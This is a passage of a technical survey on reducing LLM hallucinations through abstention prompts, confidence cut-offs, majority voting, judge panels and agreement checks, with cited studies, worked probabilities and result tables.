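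A user can find a cut-off by collecting confidence figures on questions with known answers, calculating the penalised score at each possible cut-off, and checking the best one on questions set aside for testing. Zong and colleagues describe a stricter procedure that accepts a cut-off only if a cautious upper estimate of its error rate is below the user's limit. For example, if 5 of the 100 answers above a cut-off are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The estimate has to be even more cautious when the user tries several cut-offs.

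A confidence cut-off that works in one subject may not work in another. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that spans academic disciplines, the gap between GPT-4o mini's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 13 points in biology and 47 in law. Its confidence was less reliable in the harder subject, as it got 19% of the biology questions wrong and 61% of the law questions. If a model gives nearly the same confidence score on every question, no cut-off will be useful.

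The request for confidence also affected how often GPT-5 mini abstained. When the researchers removed it from I-CALM, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and J from 0.44 to 0.30. The model withheld many more right answers along with the wrong ones. Zong and colleagues interpret the confidence figure as a self-assessment that prevents excessive abstention. But the template puts the figure after the answer, so the model has already answered or abstained by the time it writes the number. A simpler explanation is that the request gives the model another way to show doubt, so it can give an uncertain answer with a confidence of 0.3 instead of declining. If so, the request only helps when someone reads the number and discards the low-confidence answers.

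### Stating what answers and abstentions are worth

Under I-CALM's payoffs, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. At exactly 70%, an answer earns an average of 0.4 points, the same as an abstention.

GPT-5 mini did not follow the rule closely. Only 64.5% of its answers were right, but the figure would have been above 70% if it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%. Under I-CALM's scoring rule, it scored about 34 points per 100 questions, while a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 40. With the permission prompt, which never mentions points, the model would have scored about 45.

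The researchers varied the payoffs to find out which mattered. The next table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA with a request for confidence but no principles. The coverage in the last row is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Coverage | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | not mentioned | 87.8% | 49.6% |
| +1 | −1 | not mentioned | 84.8% | 48.6% |
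| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 64.8% | 40.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 69.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | about 43% | 28.5% |

Adding a 1-point penalty for wrong answers reduced coverage by only three percentage points, and adding a 0.2-point reward for abstaining reduced it by another 16. Raising the penalty to 100 points made almost no further difference, although the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. It still answered 69% of the questions and got more than 40% of those wrong.

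Offering a reward for abstaining therefore matters far more than the size of the penalty, but within the ordinary range the size of the reward matters little too. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 should have raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 60% to 90%, yet coverage barely changed. Only a reward of 40 points had a large effect, and even then the model answered about 43% of the questions, although abstaining would always have scored more. Multiplying every reward and penalty in the full I-CALM prompt by 10, 100 or 1,000 also made little difference, and coverage stayed between 51% and 58%.

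GPT-5 mini, at least at minimal reasoning effort, seems to have responded to the reward as a general cue to abstain rather than using its value in a calculation. A user who writes a scoring rule should therefore give credit for "I don't know" instead of increasing the penalty, and should measure the resulting threshold, since it may differ from the one in the prompt. Removing the payoffs from I-CALM raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the error rate from 36% to 43%.

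### Principles of honest assertion

The five principles in I-CALM, a list of virtues, also reduced errors, though it is less obvious why. Removing them raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 68% and its error rate from 36% to 42%. J fell from 0.44 to 0.38, so the principles had been making the model withhold wrong answers more often than right ones. For Gemini and Llama-3-8B, which responded weakly to payoffs, adding the principles produced the largest single improvement.

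Zong and colleagues also tested each principle alone, in a prompt that kept the payoffs and the request for confidence. The error rate among answers given was 41.8% with no principles, between 36.5% and 39.5% with any single one, and 35.5% with all five. The most effective single principle was "Do not make assumptions without evidence", whose error rate was within sampling error of the rate for all five. Anyone who wants a short prompt could start with that sentence.

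However, when the best guesses that followed abstentions are counted, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 61.4% of all questions with that principle alone, compared with 55.0% with all five. Perhaps a model puts less effort into guessing when it has just read a warning against assumptions. Worse guesses would not matter to a user who never sees them.

The researchers conclude that the principles have specific effects, beyond that of simply adding more instructions. The evidence for this is mixed. Dropping the principle about truth hurt the most, which fits their conclusion. But "Treat all topics with respect and humility" worked exactly as well alone as "Always tell the truth", though it has much less to do with facts. Some of the effect may come from the solemn tone. A neutral text of the same length would be a better comparison than no text.

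### Medical questions

Medicine is a harder test because a model must sometimes abstain when it has the medical knowledge but lacks information about the patient. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a clinical question bank. The questions came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed by another model, and one with both changes.

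Uncertainty was measured as the number of listed options a model would have to keep for the set to include the right one 90% of the time. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased this number more than removing key details did. Part of that increase may be simply because there was one more option to include. Models abstained most often when the question lacked details and abstaining was a listed option. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made almost no difference, and turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less.

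Human annotators then reviewed a sample of the questions with missing details and judged abstaining appropriate in 77.6% of them. The model abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where it should have, and 71.4% of its abstentions were appropriate. Machcha and colleagues take the last figure to mean that the model rarely abstains without need. But a model that abstained at random would be right 77.6% of the time on average, so the figure doesn't show that the model abstained on the right cases. The percentages also match a sample of 49 cases with seven abstentions, which is too few to show much.

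In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) deleted the right answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", which made abstaining the only correct response. They also described the choice as having clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when they were shown only the options and not the question.

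This is the opposite of what happened to Llama-3-8B on PopQA, and the format is a likely reason. A list of options looks like an exam and supplies a plausible answer that the model didn't have to produce. If the task allows it, an open question with permission to abstain seems safer than a multiple-choice question with "none of these" added.

A warning prompt worked much better against a different medical error. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise ordinary clinical cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. The warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

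That is a far larger improvement than any warning achieved on PopQA at similar coverage, probably because the task is easier. The model only has to question a detail it has been given, rather than recall an obscure fact, and it may already know enough medicine to notice that a named syndrome doesn't exist. An instruction could read: "The case may contain mistaken or invented details. Point out any that you can't confirm, and don't build on them." The 7.67% covers only invented details, so anyone who adopts such a prompt should also test it on cases where every detail is real, to check whether the model has begun to doubt genuine findings.

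### Signs that a warning has failed

Blanket refusal is the easiest failure to catch. Before changing the prompt, a tester can set aside some questions that the model answers correctly in ten out of ten samples. If the model abstains on several of those under the new prompt, the wording is too strong for that model and is suppressing answers in general. Removing a threat or adding a request for confidence may restore some of the lost answers, as adding the request did for GPT-5 mini.

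Added hedges are harder to spot because the reply looks more careful. Suppose a model used to write "The bridge opened in 1931" and now writes "The bridge is generally believed to have opened around 1931". If the right year is 1934, the new reply still leads the user to the same wrong date. A tester can delete the hedging words from both versions and compare the remaining claims. If the claims are the same, the prompt has changed only the style.

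Hedges can still be useful if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The tester can measure both rates. If the model hedges 60% of its errors and 15% of its right answers, a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. If it hedges 80% of both, the hedges don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and readers will soon learn to ignore them.

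Long answers need their own test, because all of Zong and colleagues' questions had short answers. In a biography, the model has to decide separately whether to include each date and place, and "I don't know" is rarely a sensible reply to the whole request. A more suitable instruction would be "Leave out any detail you aren't sure of, and list what you left out". Without the list, a reader can't tell a fact the model withheld from one it never considered.

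An abstention can also trigger a second attempt, in which case the warning prompt only has to identify the questions that merit one. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, a two-stage system let GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 abstain on medical multiple-choice questions and gave them structured medical knowledge only when they did. The models stated lower confidence on the questions where they abstained, and the second stage raised the share of questions answered correctly from 82.9% to 92.5%.

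## Sampling several answers and taking the majority

Majority voting samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the most common one, whereas a warning prompt is meant to improve a single reply. The vote is right when the correct answer appears in more samples than any one wrong answer.

### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method under the name self-consistency. It works as follows:

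1. Send the question N times, each time in a new conversation and at a temperature above zero. At zero the replies are nearly identical, which leaves nothing to count.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply. This is easiest if the prompt asks for a last line that starts with "Answer:".
3. Normalise the answers, so that "1,000" and "1000" count as one.
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent.
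5. Settle ties by a rule chosen in advance, such as picking at random among the leaders.

In symbols, if a₁, …, a_N are the extracted answers, the vote returns

â = argmax over a of Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 if it didn't. The winner only needs more votes than any other answer, so "plurality vote" would be the more exact name.

An odd N rules out ties only when there are two possible answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took votes of 50 samples from GPT-4.1 models and found ties for first place in 0.8% of votes on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ties occurred in 7.5% of votes on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Breaking ties with a rule such as "take the lowest" would favour small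 numbers or option A, so a random choice is safer.

The exact temperature seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, and the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases.

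Wang and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering and took the majority answer from 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Newer models get most such problems right on the first try, which leaves less room for improvement. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) measured 95.9% on GSM8K for a single answer from Llama 3.3 70B and 96.9% for a vote of ten.

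A user who can't see token probabilities loses almost nothing by counting every vote equally. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that reply, and the best weighting scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin.

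### What the vote converges to

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote of five is right when at least three samples are right:

P(vote right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the five samples can be right. At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. At p = 0.4 it is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when p is above 0.5 and lowers it when p is below 0.5.

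With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, 100 samples will contain about 30 right answers and about 10 of each wrong one. The most common answer is then right more than 99% of the time. With only five samples, it is right about 43% of the time if ties are settled at random, compared with 30% for a single sample.

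*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing it. With unlimited samples, majority voting therefore returns the model's most common answer. This removes scattered errors when the right answer is the most common one, but it makes consistent errors worse, because a wrong answer that appears in 60% of samples is then returned every time.

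Real sets of questions mix ones the model usually gets right with ones it usually gets wrong. For example, a set might have 100 questions with two possible answers each, where the model is right 80% of the time on each of 60 questions and 20% of the time on each of the other 40. The table gives the expected number of right answers.

| Questions | One sample | Vote of five | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
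| 60 questions at 80% | 48 | 56.5 | 60 |
| 40 questions at 20% | 8 | 2.3 | 0 |
| All 100 | 56 | 58.8 | 60 |

Accuracy rises from 56% to 58.8% with five samples, and more samples can never raise it above 60%. The average improves even though the model does worse on 40 of the questions.

More samples can also lower average accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, accuracy is 67.5% with one sample and 69.9% with five, then falls towards 50% as the number of samples grows. Accuracy on the easier half soon approaches 100%, while accuracy on the harder half keeps falling towards zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of the method, but that holds only for questions where the right answer is already the model's most likely one.

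Single-sample accuracy also doesn't show how much voting will help, which can only be learned by sampling the same questions repeatedly. A model that was right 56% of the time on every two-answer question would have the same single-sample accuracy as the model in the table, but its accuracy would approach 100% as the number of votes grew. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) includes a real case in which a model with lower single-call accuracy than another became the more accurate of the two once both used voting.

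### When voting backfires

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, August 2026) measured how often majority voting does worse than a single sample. The study put all 198 GPQA Diamond questions to two small models without a reasoning mode and took 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
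| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a right answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and then confirmed it on the other 151. Llama's result is the less surprising of the two, because random guessing would score 25%.

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average because, as in the mixed set, there were many small losses and fewer large gains. The percentages overstate the harm. A question whose chance of a correct answer drops from 10% to zero counts as a backfire, but nobody could have relied on the model for that question before voting. Voting still helped a little for a user who only wants the most correct answers in total.

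Voting would help more if the user knew which questions to vote on. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy roughly 10 to 14 points above a single sample, after allowing for the use of the same samples to make and score the choice. Bahuguna looked for a signal that could guide the choice without the key.

One program used agreement between samples to set the number of samples. It took eight, returned their most frequent answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted with all 64. It used about a third fewer samples than the plain vote, but its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the plain vote's for both models. The accuracy was similar partly because the program returns a most frequent answer either way, so it can hardly avoid an error that the model repeats across samples.

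Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when under half agreed, though only 35 questions were in its high-agreement group. Bahuguna does not explain why. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem in a larger model, GPT-4.1. In samples that graduate students had collected, its GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time.

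Token entropy also failed. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy should indicate doubt. But Bahuguna averaged it over each reply, and only one of a reply's roughly 600 tokens was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. Measuring at the answer itself didn't help. Even when a sample contradicted the majority, the model typically favored the letter it chose over the next option by hundreds of millions to one, and within a single question these odds didn't separate right samples from wrong ones. A black-box user couldn't have calculated either figure, but apparently loses little as a result.

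### Factual questions and stronger models

Most of the evidence for voting comes from mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by several methods and make a mistake at a different step each time. A model recalling someone's birthday doesn't have several methods for reaching the answer.

Oh and Lee's results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, are among the most favourable. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.1% to 56.1% for Qwen3-8B. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B improved only from 85.2% to 86.3%, which could be chance, since the sample had at most 1,000 questions. The smaller models evidently held many of the facts but didn't produce them every time. Some of the gain may also have come from undoing randomness added by the high temperature of 0.9, in which case lowering the temperature would have fixed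 that part with less computation.

On harder factual questions, taking a majority vote over more samples seldom improves accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples on SimpleQA and on FACTS Parametric, another closed-book test. Accuracy stayed roughly flat for four of the five models. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained about 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 times the computation.

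The share of wrong answers fell by about 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 5 for o3-mini. Zhao and colleagues examined the questions that a single sample got wrong but the majority vote of 15 samples did not. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini abstained on 74% of these and answered the other 26% correctly. Qwen3-8B abstained on 97%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric had more corrections than abstentions.

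The way votes are counted probably explains this. If five of 15 samples read "I don't know" and the other ten give ten different names, "I don't know" wins with five votes. Dropping abstentions before the count, as some implementations do, would return one of the ten names instead. A user who wants fewer false statements should therefore count "I don't know" as an answer. The prompts for most models in this test allowed them to abstain. The prompt for GPT-5 mini did not, because that wording made it decline more than 80% of the questions.

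Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that neither majority voting nor four more elaborate ways of combining samples consistently beat a single answer on yes-or-no questions. They took 25 samples per question from five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters, on tests of facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting. They describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for voting, but in one respect these are the least favourable, because every wrong answer is the same and the wrong votes can't be split. A right answer given 30% of the time beats seven wrong answers given 10% of the time each, but loses to a single wrong answer given 70% of the time. On the expert questions the models were right only 5.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so voting could not help.

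There is less evidence on current models, and the effects are small. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four recent models on legal documents. Taking the majority of three answers changed their accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. When the three answers were produced under different conditions, the change was +0.19 to +1.11 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The first comparison covered only 30 items, so a modest gain is still possible, but gains as large as those of 2022 are unlikely.

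One reason may be that many current models reason at length before answering. Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights. With eight samples per question on five benchmarks, Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. On GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8B model matched rose from 65% to 77% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten such comparisons.

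Reasoning also makes errors rarer, which partly makes up for concentrating them. With reasoning, the share of GPQA questions that the 8B model got right in fewer than half its samples fell from 47% to 34%. On 500 mathematics problems, a vote of eight added 1.1 points for models with reasoning and 3.5 for those without. But the reasoning models made far fewer errors to begin with, and the vote removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Althoubi suggests that the concentration of errors under reasoning explains why agreement failed in Bahuguna's study, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode.

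Voting has helped more when the samples differ in more than their wording. *Aviary* (2024) tested programs built on language models that used tools to answer multiple-choice questions about scientific papers and DNA sequences. Voting raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the model without tools. Each run could take different steps, which may have spread the errors across more of the wrong answers. The models tested are old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current ones.

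A user can also pool answers from different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote also counts weak models as much as strong ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that panels of different models can be more accurate than repeated samples from one model, but only to the extent that their errors differ.

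### Votes on long answers

Majority voting works when any two answers are clearly the same or different. Two sampled biographies will almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues noted that extending the method to open-ended text would require a way to measure whether two responses agree.

The simplest extension of majority voting returns the most typical response. In universal self-consistency, the user pastes all the sampled answers into a new prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the rest, so the method needs only black-box access. Oh and Lee tested it with ten sampled answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 judged whether the free-form answers were true.

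| Model | Truthful answers, one response | Truthful answers, most typical of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.0% | 50.6% |

The gains are modest, and one model got slightly worse. Asking a model to find the majority is also less reliable than counting. On GSM8K, where a program can count matching answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.2% with an ordinary vote and 86.2% when the model picked the most consistent reply. It is best to have the model choose only when answers can't be reduced to a short string.

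Returning a whole response also keeps its one-off errors. The most typical of five biographies may still contain a wrong date that none of the others has. Merging the claims that recur across responses avoids this. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes the idea behind one such method, Atomic Self-Consistency, which splits every response into single facts, groups the facts that match, and treats those in larger groups as more likely to be true. A model then writes a new answer from the facts that pass a chosen threshold.

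Suppose five sampled biographies of a chemist all give the same birthplace, four mention a doctorate in 1958 and one mentions a prize in 1971. A threshold of three keeps only the details that appear in at least three biographies, so it removes the prize. The other four biographies omitted the prize but didn't contradict it, so the vote may have removed either a hallucination or a true detail. Raising the threshold makes the answer safer but shorter. No threshold will remove a misconception that appears in all five biographies.

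*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) tested this kind of merging method on biographies and on paragraphs of facts about PopQA subjects. At nearly every threshold, the method gave the best available trade-off between the share of claims that were true and the number of true claims. When it abstained because too little content recurred across the samples, the original responses had mostly been inaccurate.

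Voting on individual claims requires matching them across responses, which is difficult when one says "took her doctorate in 1958" and another says "finished her studies in the late fifties". *DECK* (2026), a study of how consistency relates to hallucination, lists this matching as an open problem. Matching that is too strict makes true claims look rare, so they are dropped, while matching that is too loose can count votes for the right date towards a wrong one.

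The rewriting step can also add errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) ran biographies through a pipeline that split them into claims and merged the claims again. The output should have been entirely factual but was 93% to 94% factual. In five of the 20 faulty outputs the researchers inspected, the merging step had introduced the false statement. A user can avoid this risk by listing the surviving claims instead of having a model turn them into prose.

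### Votes by model judges

A user can have a model judge each sampled answer, then take a majority vote on the verdicts instead of the answers. This could keep a correct answer that appears only once, which an ordinary majority vote would discard.

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) derive a guarantee for a system in which a judge picks from several runs, on tasks like finding a particular word in a supplied text. If each run is independently right with probability p, the chance that N runs are all wrong is (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.3, ten runs all fail less than 3% of the time, so they very probably include a right answer, which the judge must then identify.

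Let q be the chance that one judge vote accepts a wrong answer. If q is below one half, the chance that a majority of K votes accepts it is at most

e^(−2K(1/2 − q)²)

which shrinks exponentially as K grows. At q = 0.25, the actual chance falls from 25% with one vote to 10% with five and 1.2% with 17. Suppose the judge also accepts right answers 75% of the time. With p = 0.3, a randomly chosen answer is wrong 70% of the time. Among answers that pass one judge vote, 44% are wrong, and among those that then pass a panel of 17, only about 1% are.

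The guarantee requires a fixed input and a task with a definite right answer. Each run and each vote must take place in a fresh conversation and be independent of the others. The judge must accept right answers more than half the time and wrong ones less than half the time.

Independence is the doubtful assumption. A judge with an average q of 25% may accept every wrong answer a quarter of the time, in which case voting works as expected. It may also accept the same quarter of the wrong answers every time and never accept the rest, in which case 17 votes give the same result as one. The mixed set had the same problem with answers instead of verdicts. Fresh conversations prevent one vote from influencing another, but they don't stop the same model from misjudging the same answer in the same way.

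Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiment can't show which case is realistic, because its judge was simulated. A real model, Qwen3-4B, produced the answers, but a program judged them by taking the correct verdict and flipping it at random 25% of the time. The random flips made the errors independent, so the close match between results and theory confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real judges. Rautenberg and Schippkus also note that judges are often perfect when asked whether an answer is exactly a given word, but a user who could supply that word wouldn't need the system.

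In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models act as judges, accepting or rejecting items in four tasks, such as checking claims against evidence and reviewing code. They collected 174,384 votes. They treat each vote as the result of one component shared by all the judges and another specific to that vote. The correlation ρ measures how much is shared, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for copies. For repeated votes by the same model, the median ρ was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001 on average.

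Different models did better, with an average correlation of about 0.6, but that still limits what a panel can achieve. For judges with accuracy p above one half, the error of an unlimited panel approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With judges that are right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 14%. Adding judges removes less than a third of a single judge's 20% error rate, however many the user pays for.

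Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. A user can test a judge by giving it 50 answers known to be wrong and asking for five verdicts on each, in separate conversations. If the judge accepts the same few wrong answers every time, more votes from it won't catch them.

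## Withholding an answer when samples disagree

An agreement check draws the same samples as a majority vote but can withhold the answer when they disagree. If five samples give five different years for a battle, a vote still returns one of them, while an agreement check returns "I don't know". The check cannot correct a wrong answer, so it is only worth using if most of the answers it withholds are wrong.

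### The procedure

1. Ask the question once at a low temperature. The reply is the main answer.
2. Ask it k more times at a temperature of about 1, each time in a new conversation.
3. Judge whether each new reply means the same as the main answer. An "I don't know" counts as a mismatch.
4. Divide the number of matches by k to get the agreement.
5. Return the main answer if the agreement reaches a chosen level, and abstain otherwise.

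Some versions group all the samples by meaning, as a vote does, without singling out a main answer, and return the largest group's answer if the group is large enough. Kalai and colleagues also tried the smallest possible check, which compares two answers. Most studies draw ten samples, though *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains flatten after about three to five.

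A program can compare short answers once it has normalised them. Longer ones need a judge, which can be an LLM or an entailment classifier (a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another). The judge's instructions have to fit the questions. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) told their judge to compare only the person, group or place that answers the question, and to ignore numbers and dates. Those instructions work for "Which band recorded this song?", but on a question about a birthday the judge might treat ten different dates as agreement.

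### Choosing the level on graded questions

A tester can choose the level of agreement required the same way as a confidence cut-off, by comparing penalised scores on graded questions and then checking the best level on questions set aside. Ten extra samples give only eleven possible levels to compare.

The mixed set from the section on voting illustrates the uses and limits of answering only when five samples are identical. It has 60 questions that the model gets right 80% of the time and 40 that it gets right 20% of the time.

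If each question has a single wrong answer that the model repeats, all five samples are right on one of the 60 easier questions with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which yields about 19.7 right answers. On the 40 harder questions, all five samples give the same wrong answer with the same probability, which yields about 13.1 wrong answers. Coverage is about 33%, and about 40% of the answers given are wrong. A single sample would be wrong 44% of the time, so the check withholds two-thirds of the answers and lowers the error rate by only about four percentage points.

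If the wrong answers to the 40 harder questions instead scatter over eight alternatives at 10% each, the probability that five samples give the same wrong answer is 8 × 0.1⁵, or 0.00008. Coverage falls to about 20%, but only about 0.1% of the answers given are wrong.

| Identical answers required | Coverage, repeated errors | Error rate, repeated errors | Coverage, scattered errors | Error rate, scattered errors |
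|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 41.2% | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74.4% | 40.2% | 45.1% | 1.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 40.0% | 19.7% | 0.1% |

Real question sets contain both scattered and repeated errors. With scattered errors, the best agreement threshold depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Requiring three of five samples to agree scores highest when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and requiring four scores highest at L = 9. Requiring all five is best only when L is above about 47, because it withholds so many right answers. With repeated errors, no threshold brings the error rate below 40%.

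An agreement threshold chosen by intuition can be far too loose. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first accepted an answer whenever at least four of seven samples matched. On three sets of multi-step questions, this withheld only about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on average. The best threshold they found was always six or seven of seven, which withheld 68% of the errors. The share of withheld answers that were wrong fell only from about 75% to 67%. The results for the stricter threshold are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose it using the same questions they tested it on.

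Agreement thresholds seem to carry over to new questions of the same kind. Xue and colleagues set theirs on 400 questions, and they worked almost as well on 400 others from the same dataset. How precisely a threshold can be set depends on the number of right answers or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. If a model errs on 5% of questions, a set of 400 contains only 20 errors to use in setting the threshold.

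### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 to check whole passages. It compares each sentence of a response with several other sampled responses and gives the sentence a high score when they don't support it. A user can then remove or look up the high-scoring sentences instead of discarding the whole response.

In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) tested an updated version of SelfCheckGPT on FELM, a set of 847 questions with responses that people had checked sentence by sentence. SelfCheckGPT flagged 54% of the wrong sentences, but only 41% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Deleting every flagged sentence would have removed more correct sentences than wrong ones. The check was still useful for finding errors, since GPT-4 found only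 24% of the wrong sentences when asked to judge each one without samples to compare.

Semantic entropy, which also dates from 2023, measures how widely the answers to one question are spread. It groups the samples by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. Some versions weight the groups by token probabilities, but the sampled form only counts replies, so it works with black-box access. H is 0 when ten samples all agree and 3.3 when all ten differ. It also separates cases that simple agreement treats alike. If seven samples agree and the other three share a rival answer, H is 0.88. If the other three all differ, H is 1.36.

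That extra detail appears to matter little in practice. Xue and colleagues estimated how well any formula of this kind could do by training a neural network to predict errors from the agreement between every pair of ten samples. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer is scored as more likely to be wrong than a right one, where 50% is guessing. On two sets of factual questions, the best existing formula always came close to the network. Semantic entropy had no special advantage, and the simple average of disagreement between pairs was among the stronger formulas. The network only approximates the true limit, and the three models tested are now old, but a user has little reason to look for a better formula. Further improvement has to come from information that repeated samples of one prompt don't contain.

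### What the half-agreement rule costs

Altinisik and colleagues tested a rule on TriviaQA with eight small open models. The rule returns the main answer if at least half of the other samples support it. The table gives five of the results, per 100 questions, with Youden's J calculated from the totals.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | J |
|---|---|---|---|
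| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.0 | 22.0 → 11.3 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 → 72.8 | 23.1 → 13.7 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 54.9 | 32.2 → 6.9 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 0.22 |

For Gemma-2-9B, the rule halved the wrong answers and lost only three right ones, which is worthwhile at almost any penalty for wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B has a higher J, but it lost 21.5 right answers to avoid 12.7 wrong ones. The rule would raise its penalised score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 1.7 times the credit for a right one. Qwen2.5-3B stopped answering most questions, including nearly three-quarters of those it had got right.

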